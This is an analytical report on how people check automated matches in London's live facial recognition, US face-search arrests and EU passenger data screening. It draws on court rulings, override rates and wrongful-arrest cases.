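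Officers who receive an alert have to decide whether to act on it before the person disappears. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 40 metres in half a minute, and a side street or station entrance may be closer than that. Most of the shift passes without an alert. At Oxford Circus on 23 July 2026, the cameras scanned roughly 50,000 faces in just over six hours, more than two a second, and raised 12 alerts, about one every half hour.

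The Metropolitan Police has also tested cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London. Staff monitor the cameras remotely while officers wait nearby to respond to alerts, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

Under the policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and officers must consider whether lighting, the camera or the person's appearance could have caused a mistake. However, the "general expectation" is that they will approach the person. Officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, so they should normally make further enquiries first.

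### Forty-two matches in the trials

The most detailed independent account of officers making these decisions is Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They observed six of the ten test deployments, beginning in June 2018 at a shopping centre in Stratford, and sat in the control rooms while officers discussed the matches and sent colleagues to intercept people. The software has changed since, so the results are historical, but the force has published nothing comparable about its officers' decisions.

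| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who proved to be someone else | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was on the watchlist | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers rejected 38% of the matches, so they weren't just approving every one. But 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. If the officers had required a match to be more likely right than wrong, most of the stops should have been correct. Either they overestimated how alike the faces were, or they were willing to stop people on less than even odds.

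Fussey and Murray criticise a "presumption to intervene", in which an officer assumes that an alert calls for a stop and looks for a reason not to make one. This presumption would explain the second possibility. The "general expectation" in the 2024 policy puts much the same assumption in writing, although the policy also tells officers not to treat a stop as automatic.

Nobody knows how many of the 16 rejections were right, because the officers let those people walk on without checking who they were. If all 16 matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors before anyone was stopped. At the other extreme, they caught none and let 16 people on the watchlist go. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, since the software was so often wrong even when a match looked credible. Still, the often-repeated figure that the system was right in only 19% of cases, or eight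 out of 42, is a minimum, because it counts every rejected match and every person lost in the crowd as a failure.

### Ten false alerts in a year

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. Ten alerts were false. Officers didn't stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

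The force describes this as a false alert rate of 0.0003% of all faces scanned, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. There were 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments that year (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*), so about one in 200 was false, compared with at least one in three during the trials.

Most of the improvement had happened by 2024. Holgate and Farbey report that 2.1% of alerts were false between January and 10 September of that year. The force raised the threshold in July, and none of the 453 alerts it recorded after 10 September that year were false.

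Officers' checks of the matches seem to work less well than the software. By 10 October 2025, the year's count of false alerts had risen to 12, and police did not approach the person in four of those cases. Officers' judgment therefore prevented an approach in at most a third of the cases, since officers may have failed to find the person rather than rejected the match. Twelve cases are too few to compare with the trials, but they don't support the idea that officers normally catch the mistake before stopping someone.

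The force doesn't publish how many alerts its officers dismiss. The nearest thing is its log of deployments, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Adding up its rows from 6 January to 16 October gives these totals:

| | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,878 | |
| Arrests | 1,496 | 52% |
| Other outcomes | 312 | 11% |
| No action | 1,051 | 37% |
| Confirmed false alerts | 17 | 0.6% |

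(The outcomes fall slightly short of the total because some rows are incomplete. False alerts overlap with them.)

"No action" is not defined in the log. It could cover a match an officer rejected, a person who got away, or a person officers stopped but had no reason to arrest. The last group may be large. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found only three in breach of their conditions, but the alerts for the other 27 could all have been correct. The override rate before a stop was therefore somewhere between almost zero and about 37%, too wide a range to be useful.

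The official count of false alerts may be too low. The log sorts unconfirmed alerts into true and false, and it lists about 50 as true and none as false. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that observes the deployments, says it has seen people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and that the police sometimes recorded those matches as true without further verification. If all 50 or so were wrong, the number of false alerts would be almost four times the official count. Only about 2% of alerts would then be false, so the software would still be far better than in the trials.

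The software can also match a face correctly but flag someone whom officers have no reason to stop. Fussey and Murray saw officers stop people on the basis of outdated information. In some cases the courts had already dealt with the serious offence that had put the person on the watchlist. An officer comparing the two pictures would have agreed with the match, so somebody had to check the person's record to notice the error. Such cases don't count as false alerts, so the force's statement that no false alert has ever led to an arrest doesn't rule out a wrongful arrest after a correct match.

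### How accuracy changes the officer's task

An officer who is reasonably good at comparing faces does a lot of good by rejecting doubtful alerts when half of all alerts are wrong, but can do more harm than good by rejecting them when nearly all alerts are right.

Suppose officers reject 90% of the wrong matches and 10% of the correct ones. The invented figures below show the results for 2,000 alerts from a poor algorithm, which is wrong half the time, and 2,000 from a good one, which is wrong about as often as the force says its system was in the year to September 2025.

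| | Poor algorithm | Good algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong matches rejected (corrective overrides) | 900 | 9 |
| Correct matches rejected | 100 | 199 |
| Override rate | 50% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that are corrective | 90% | 4% |
| Innocent people stopped | 100 | 1 |

With the good algorithm, officers let 199 people on the watchlist go to spare nine innocent people a stop. Some readers will find that acceptable if the stop is frightening and most of the 199 had committed no new offence, but a police commander looking for violent offenders probably won't. There were ten false alerts in 203 deployments, so an officer could work about twenty shifts before seeing one. Officers who learn how often the system is right will become reluctant to reject any alert, and their own experience will support that reluctance.

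The example also overestimates how well officers catch errors, because it assumes that wrong matches are equally easy to recognise in both cases. A poor algorithm confuses people who don't look much alike, and a human can see the difference. Better software or a higher threshold removes those errors first, and the remaining errors mostly involve people who closely resemble someone on the list. These are harder for officers to catch, since people in experiments often make mistakes when comparing photographs of strangers.

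The remaining errors may not be spread evenly. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people in the false alerts of 2024–25 were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance could be chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were black, eight or more out of ten would be expected by chance in about one such year in 18. If 40% were, it would be about one in 80, and only about one Londoner in seven is black. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false match needs a similar face on the list. In tests with far more comparisons than these ten alerts, the National Physical Laboratory had found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but it did find a racial bias at lower thresholds.

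An officer who can't tell two faces apart can still ask the passer-by for a name, an address and perhaps an identity document, none of which the camera recorded. In practice, questioning someone in the street is therefore a better check than comparing pictures, but the police have to stop an innocent person before they can question them.

### Shaun Thompson at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a black Londoner then in his thirties, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past the cameras near London Bridge station, and police stopped him because the system had wrongly matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

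Brothers can look alike enough to produce a false match even at a high threshold, and it is hard to blame the officers for accepting the match on the pictures. It is more troubling that, according to the judgment, they went on questioning Thompson and made him prove who he was even though they doubted he was the man on the list. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they let him go after checking the information about his brother on the Police National Computer.

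Unlike the claimants in Michigan, Thompson was talking face to face with people who had the authority to end the matter on the spot and a database that could settle it. They were inclined to believe him, but their doubt about the match led them to make more demands on him rather than end the stop. He had to prove he wasn't the wanted man, although the police had little reason left to think he was. People in Britain have no general duty to carry identity papers, and someone without a passport on their phone might have had to choose between fingerprints and a police station.

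The force's statistics would count this as a false alert without an arrest, and would not show that Thompson was threatened with one. He told the BBC that the stop had been "intimidating" and "aggressive", and told the court that he was afraid of being wrongly identified again. The force says the six people stopped in 2024–25 had shorter encounters, but it has not said what they had to do to convince officers that they had been misidentified.

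Thompson obtained a remedy by suing. In May 2024 he and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy then in force. The police were already reviewing the policy and replaced it that September. In December the two sides agreed that Thompson and Carlo would withdraw their claims about the old policy, and the force paid Thompson a settlement. No court ruled on whether his stop was lawful.

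### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Carlo then argued that the new policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life, free expression or peaceful assembly must be based on rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police failed this test, because its rules didn't settle who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

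On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the London claim ([2026] EWHC 915 (Admin)). The judges, Holgate and Farbey, found that the new policy restricts the purposes, watchlists and locations of deployments, and that these restrictions work together. The cameras may be used only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence locates someone the police are looking for. A senior officer must also decide each time whether the deployment is proportionate. The court held that these limits were enough to make the policy lawful on the point in dispute.

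The judges were not asked whether the human check works. They quoted the rules on how officers should handle an alert, including the expectation that it will generally lead to a stop, but the claimants had not challenged those rules. The claimants also had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, disputed the laboratory's accuracy tests or relied on the police's statutory equality duty. The judges excluded most of the evidence about practice. Carlo had described officers stopping people for covering their faces near the cameras, which would mean a stop without any alert to review. The judges refused to admit that statement because the case was about the text of the policy. They also excluded an academic's analysis of how much of London the cameras could cover, which the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes as irrelevant to the legal question.

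The court expressly declined to consider the merits of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. Its ruling therefore did not confirm that officers were using the technology "responsibly and with care", contrary to what the commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also points to significant questions that the narrow challenge left unanswered.

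A new claimant could bring some of the open questions to court, such as whether officers who doubt a match may keep someone in the street until he proves his identity.

Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study the use of probabilistic systems in policing, doubt that courts are the right place to supervise live facial recognition. They ask who will check that officers have reasonable suspicion when a match is part of the reason for a stop or arrest, and call for an independent regulator with the power to intervene in practice. Rowley wants Parliament to enable the technology and not to "over-regulate" it.

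Britain has no statute written specifically for live facial recognition. The Home Office consulted on a legal framework for police use of the technology from December 2025 to February 2026. The force must delete each watchlist within 24 hours and most footage within 31 days. As with Queensland's traffic cameras, this protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking a rejected match later. Any new regulator would therefore have to work quickly or change the deletion rules.

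## Arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States

American detectives mostly use facial recognition after a crime, on a still image from a security camera. They can take weeks to check the result before asking a judge for an arrest warrant, while officers in London have seconds to judge a match before the person walks away. Police in the United States have still arrested people who were hundreds of miles from the crime, some of whom spent months in jail, even though detectives with weeks to check should catch nearly every wrong match.

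### From a still image to a list of candidates

A retrospective search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a video. Software compares the face with a database of mugshots, driver's licence photos or pictures from social media, and ranks the most similar faces. Florida police use a system called FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, more than 260 agencies could search the system's tens of millions of photographs in 2021.

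Detectives are supposed to treat a candidate as a lead and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as phone location data, a payment record or a work schedule. They need this evidence because a search can return candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database. Every candidate is then wrong, as one arrested man's lawyers point out in a complaint quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). Like the scores in London, a "93% match" measures how similar two faces are, not the chance that the match is right.

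The override rate is even less informative for facial recognition searches than for traffic cameras. If the software lists eight candidates, at least seven are wrong. A detective who picks one has rejected 87.5% of the output but may still have chosen an innocent person.

### How well people compare the faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and eight candidates, and had to decide whether the person in the photograph was among them. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, so ordinary practice doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage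 points more accurate than both groups.

Those participants saw no verdict from the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they came from a computer or a human. Volunteers with labels were still just as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. A detective who has seen a high score may likewise study both pictures carefully and still accept a resemblance that would otherwise have seemed too weak.

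Carragher and Hancock (2023), in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, ran five experiments with a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. People did better with its help than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its mistakes on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly without help. In a 2024 follow-up by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, with 160 participants and a system that was 95% accurate, a few people got a perfect score, but the average was again lower than the system's.

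The experiments give little reason to expect that a second look at the same two faces will catch most wrong matches. However, the participants were volunteers who mostly compared one pair at a time, and a detective with a real case may take more care.

### When a witness picks the candidate

Detectives often show a witness a lineup that includes the candidate's photograph. If the witness picks the candidate, that is not independent evidence, because the software has already searched a huge database for someone who resembles the culprit. The other photographs in the lineup show people who resemble the candidate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) that an innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

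The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose detectives hold 100 lineups, and the suspect is guilty in half of them. Witnesses recognise a guilty suspect 60% of the time. They wrongly pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found that person through a source such as a tip-off, but 40% of the time if police used a facial recognition search.

| | Suspect from a tip-off | Suspect from a face search |
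|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects picked | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Innocent suspects picked | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Share of identifications that are wrong | 14% | 40% |

After the tip-off, the witness's choice raises the chance that the suspect is guilty from 50% to 86%. After the face search, the same choice raises that chance only to 60%, although the witness is just as confident and the lineup looks the same on paper.

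Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, after a facial recognition search of petrol station video produced her picture and the victim picked her from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail. The Associated Press report *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* says that Detroit police no longer make arrests based on lineups that come from a facial recognition search.

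### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled on a case in which the detective hadn't held a lineup. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives the dates and facts from the opinion. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driving licence was fake and refused, so he left. The security cameras had a clear view of his face.

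Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a frame from the video through facial recognition software. It returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, but the record doesn't explain why. In the images in the case, Osorio and the suspect are both black men with facial hair, but they differ in head shape, haircut, features and complexion. Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that the two men matched, without mentioning facial recognition.

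A judge issued a warrant, and police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, on 9 January 2025. (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, the year of the bank visit.) The authorities sent him to Kentucky, where he was released on bail on 24 January and a grand jury indicted him in March. On 7 May prosecutors dropped the case for good because he had shown he was working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

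Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge and the rest of the application doesn't amount to probable cause. Meredith found that, without the claim about tools and matching photographs, Kilmer's application described a crime but didn't connect Osorio to it. Florence's own policy treated a match as a lead that couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation, so Kilmer had reason to know he needed more than a match.

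Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law, because no earlier case had forbidden an arrest based solely on facial recognition. Meredith replied that existing rulings on unreliable evidence and misleading statements had clearly established the law, and that the violation was obvious in any case. He compared Kilmer to a detective who identifies a bank robber by asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

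The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't establish what Kilmer did. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he investigated further. Other courts can follow the opinion but don't have to.

It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. In August 2025 another federal judge, Judith Levy, dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit. She called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. The victim's identification is the clearest difference between the two cases. If other courts treat that difference as decisive, a detective could avoid liability by holding a lineup that adds very little to the match. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so its appeals court could settle the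 question for both states.

### What the judge doesn't see

The judge who signs a warrant could catch a weak facial recognition match, but only if the application mentions the match. In Louisiana, a detective used a match from the company Clearview AI to get a warrant for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana. The affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source", according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The same judge signed warrants against two other people for the same theft, based on the same wording, and the sheriff's office later withdrew those too.

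In a Cleveland murder case, a detective wrote that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert from a regional intelligence centre. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting the defence, says the detective knew that the result was only a lead and that the facial recognition search had returned several people. The trial court suppressed the evidence from Tolbert's apartment. The ruling penalises the omission whether or not Tolbert is guilty, so police who hide a search can also lose a case against the right person.

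New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must tell defendants about any use of facial recognition, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported the defence. Disclosure helps defendants challenge the match in court, but only after the police have arrested them.

### Three cases in Jacksonville

Three wrongful arrests involving the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, drew attention in 2026, though one of the arrests was made in 2024. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in nearby Jacksonville Beach. An officer used a phone to photograph the security video as it appeared on a screen, and the sheriff's office ran the grainy photos through the facial recognition system FACES. The search returned Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a 93% match.

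Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) lists the leads that, according to the lawsuit, police didn't follow. The suspect was collecting an order placed in advance, so there was probably an account with a name and a payment card. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who was from the other side of the state. The investigator did search licence plate records, and found no record of Dillon's vehicles in the area within 48 hours of the incident. In ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers argue that police let the software "stand in for an investigation".

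The police deny relying on the match alone. Two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would "probably kick" a detective out of his office for offering only a match as probable cause.

Jalil Richardson's case was similar. In April 2025 someone sold a stolen car in a Jacksonville car park, and a search of the surveillance footage returned Richardson as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. Reason magazine found only one other investigative step, a photo lineup shown to the witness and his brother. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor.

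*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (The Florida Trib, 2026) describes a different mistake, whose victim it calls Nick. During an undercover operation, someone sent sexual messages to an officer posing as a 13-year-old girl, along with photographs of Nick taken from the internet. Facial recognition led police to Nick, who was the man in the photographs, so even a perfect facial examiner would have confirmed the match. Police had to trace the messages to find the sender.

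### At least fifteen

Reason reported in June 2026 that the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom police had arrested since 2019 because of false facial recognition matches. The true number could be much higher, because people can't report that software misidentified them if the police never mention the search. A defendant who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never find out about the search. Nick's case became public after the ACLU's figure appeared, and it might not count as a false match anyway because the software matched his face correctly.

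The count can't be turned into an error rate either, because nobody knows how many searches the police run or how many lead to arrests. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* found that police in Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025. Several searches can belong to one case, and some were for other agencies. Fifteen wrongful arrests in seven years would be a tiny share of all searches nationally, but most searches probably don't lead to an arrest. The useful figure would be the share of arrests following a search that are wrongful, which police could calculate only if they recorded the outcome of each search. The model policy of the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet at least includes a requirement to keep records of every search.

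### Who could let them go

| | Time in jail | How the person got out | What cleared the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osorio | 15 days | Bail | Proof that he was at work |
| Dillon | One night | Bail | Proof that he was at work |
| Nick | One night | Bail | Not reported |
| Reid | 6 days | Sheriff's office withdrew the warrants | Physical differences from the suspect |
| Richardson | 86 days | Prosecutors dropped the charges | Not reported |
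| Angela Lipps | Nearly 6 months | Prosecutors dropped the charges | Bank records |

Osorio and Dillon still faced charges after they were released on bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges 118 days after the arrest in Osorio's case and more than two months after the arrest in Dillon's.

A police officer who phoned Dillon in December 2023, eight months before the arrest, was the first person who could have prevented it. According to WUSF, Dillon told the officer that he had the wrong man and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer had access to the evidence, but Dillon was still arrested. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's live face-matching alert, even though he had valid identification. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer later testified that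 the arrest should never have happened.

People arrested outside the state where the crime took place have a harder time. Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, went to jail in July 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the search and passed the match to a Fargo detective. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo's police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training. The city says its investigators also used other methods and broke no law.

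According to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, Lipps spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting transfer. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), a court in the state of arrest can't reopen the other state's finding of probable cause. It can check whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, but this didn't help Lipps because the warrant named her. Prisoners can try to prove they were elsewhere during the crime, but they have to collect the evidence from jail. After Lipps was transferred to North Dakota, her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors released her on Christmas Eve.

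Defence lawyers also supplied the evidence that cleared Dillon and Reid. Dillon was cleared by a work record, which police could have looked for before arresting him. Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Lost Everything’* reports that Richardson spent about 50 days in a Jacksonville jail while his lawyer tried to show that police had the wrong man. Richardson told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

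## Screening of airline passengers in the European Union

Since 2016, an EU directive has required a human to review every automated match of an airline passenger before the police or customs receive it. Reviewers had been rejecting about five matches in six when the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The court did so in part because it relied on the reviewers to catch mistaken matches.

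### From the booking to the airport

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the file an airline keeps on a booking. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the system's first two years, the file can include the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, payment method, seat and baggage. These details are unverified and less reliable than the passport data airlines collect separately at check-in.

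The 2016 directive requires airlines to send the records for all flights into and out of the EU to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state concerned. Member states can add flights within the EU. (Denmark doesn't take part.) The unit receives the records one to two days before departure, and its software compares them with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for, such as the EU's Schengen Information System and Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents. The software also applies preset criteria that describe a pattern of behaviour, which can single out a person the authorities know nothing else about. One of the Commission's examples is a passenger who buys a ticket at the last moment, pays in cash and flies on a route popular with drug traffickers.

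An employee of the unit then reviews each match and confirms or discards it, for example because the passenger merely shares a name with someone on a watchlist. Confirmed matches go to the police, customs or another authority, which decides what to do. That authority can't base a harmful decision on the automated result alone, as is also the case under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. Two people can therefore correct a wrong match: the employee, who sees the booking, and the officer at the airport, who can ask for a passport. The passenger has no say in the employee's review and may not know why the officer is asking questions.

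### Where the five in six comes from

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) states that the matches in 2018 and 2019 proved incorrect for "at least five out of six individuals identified". The court relied on the Commission's review, which gives the share of all passengers whom the software flagged and the share whom the units passed on to the authorities.

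| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Flagged, per million passengers | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on, per million passengers | 400 | 1,100 |
| Share of flagged passengers rejected by reviewers | 84% | 81% |

The share for 2019 is slightly below five in six, even allowing for rounding, so "about" would have been more accurate than "at least".

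The figure is an override rate, and the court treated the rejected matches as software errors. Some of them may have identified the right person but been rejected because of the offence involved. The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime, and the Commission reports that some states tell their units to hold back matches for other offences.

A high share of wrong matches is normal when few of the people screened are wanted. Suppose 1,000 out of a million passengers are wanted, and the software finds all of them but also wrongly matches one in 200 of the others. It will flag about 6,000 people, five in six of them wrongly. Queensland's camera vendor rejected an even larger share of its flags, about 95%.

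### What the court expects of the reviewer

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the suitability of the screening "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification". It therefore described the reviewer's task in some detail.

The unit must hold back a match if the review finds nothing "capable of giving rise, to the requisite legal standard, to a reasonable suspicion", or if the unit has reason to believe the result is discriminatory. This is a stricter starting point than in London, where, under police policy, officers are generally expected to approach the person after an alert.

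Each unit must establish "in a clear and precise manner, objective review criteria", which its staff use to decide whether the passenger may really be involved in a relevant offence. National law must give the staff clear rules and ensure a "uniform administrative practice", so that the result doesn't depend on who is on duty. The unit also needs enough staff and equipment. When the authorities decide what to do, they must prefer the human reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

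The unit has to document its processing, including the human reviews, so that others can check later whether it was lawful. The court cut the general storage period for passenger data from five years to six months. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), units must still keep their logs for five years. An auditor who arrives after a year may therefore find a record of a rejected match but not the booking that the employee looked at. Some records were incomplete even before the ruling. In 2020 the Commission found that three member states had not written all the required log contents into their laws.

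The court also barred the units from using self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", because the directive calls for "pre-determined" criteria. The judges feared that nobody would be able to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the human review pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result. A reviewer needs to know what the software reacted to, such as a late booking and a cash payment, to look for an innocent explanation. It is less clear whether a unit could use a machine-learning model that its staff had approved and then frozen. Such a model wouldn't change its own criteria, but the court's objection to opaque software would still apply.

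Units must regularly update their criteria based on experience, partly to reduce false matches. To do this, they need to know what happened to the passengers they passed on to the police and other authorities. The European Commission reported that in some member states these authorities gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. One state said it had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases. Reviewers there could follow every rule the court later set out and still not learn which of their decisions had been wrong.

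### A right that depends on knowing about the match

A passenger whom the software flags but a reviewer clears will probably never hear about it, and the only harm is that an official studied the booking. A passenger whose match goes to the police has more reason to complain, and the court dealt with that person's rights at two stages.

Before any lawsuit, the authorities must ensure that the passenger "is able to understand how those criteria and those programs work", but they need not reveal the criteria themselves. The explanation must let the passenger decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court, and it must also cover the criteria the human reviewer used. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the preset criteria and how the software applies them. The passenger must be able to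 do the same, except where state security is at risk.

None of this helps a passenger who doesn't know about the match. For example, officers might question a woman after every flight because she has the same name as a wanted person. She could clear up the confusion by showing a human her date of birth and passport number, and each unit is supposed to have a data protection officer whom passengers can contact. But if the airport officers don't mention the match, she may think they picked her at random and see no reason to contact the data protection officer. Most member states publish general information about passengers' rights online, which wouldn't tell her that the software had flagged her.

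According to two commentaries, Verfassungsblog (2023) and *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the judgment appears to require the authorities to notify people after a match. Verfassungsblog adds that neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contain such a duty. The European Data Protection Board has since called for "comprehensive information" for the people concerned, with certain exceptions, and for clear national rules, but it did not say when the authorities must tell a passenger about a match.

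Some of the secrecy is justified, because telling passengers beforehand would defeat the purpose of police observation or a covert check. German officers acted on 2,549 alerts for such measures in 2025 after matches in passenger data. The justification no longer applies once an officer has established that the passenger is not the person in the alert.

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, brought the case that led to the 2022 judgment, rather than a wrongly matched passenger. It challenged Belgium's passenger data law in July 2017. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* explains that associations in Belgium can challenge a law directly without an affected person taking part. In countries without that option, it may be much harder to get a court to examine the screening at all.

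### Whether five in six is too many

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) called it regrettable that the directive had survived. Critics see the error rate as an argument against the whole system. EU law allows such a serious intrusion into everyone's privacy only if it is suitable for its purpose, and they doubt that screening can be suitable when it is usually wrong about the people it flags.

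The court agreed that the false matches and the criminals the software misses could limit the system's suitability, but it still considered the screening suitable because the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. The Commission's review gives examples, including a fugitive sentenced to six years in prison for drug offences, whom police arrested on landing. Verfassungsblog criticises the court for not saying how many false matches would be too many.

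The five-in-six figure is weaker evidence for the critics than it sounds, because a match that a reviewer quickly discards does the passenger little harm. It is also weak evidence for the court's solution, because careless reviewers could reject a lot of matches too, and the court cited no test of whether reviewers reject the right ones. Innocent passengers face questioning if reviewers confirm many wrong matches, and the screening loses much of its value if they discard many correct ones.

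### Newer figures from Germany

In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board still saw "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states. Germany publishes detailed figures in government answers to members of parliament. The figures below come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) for 2024 and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) for 2025.

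| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases rejected | 58% | 59% |

In 2022 the German unit rejected about 80% of matches, passing on 87,845 of 441,608, according to an earlier Bundestag document. The newer figures combine several matches for the same passenger and flight into one case, so the difference doesn't prove that the software has improved.

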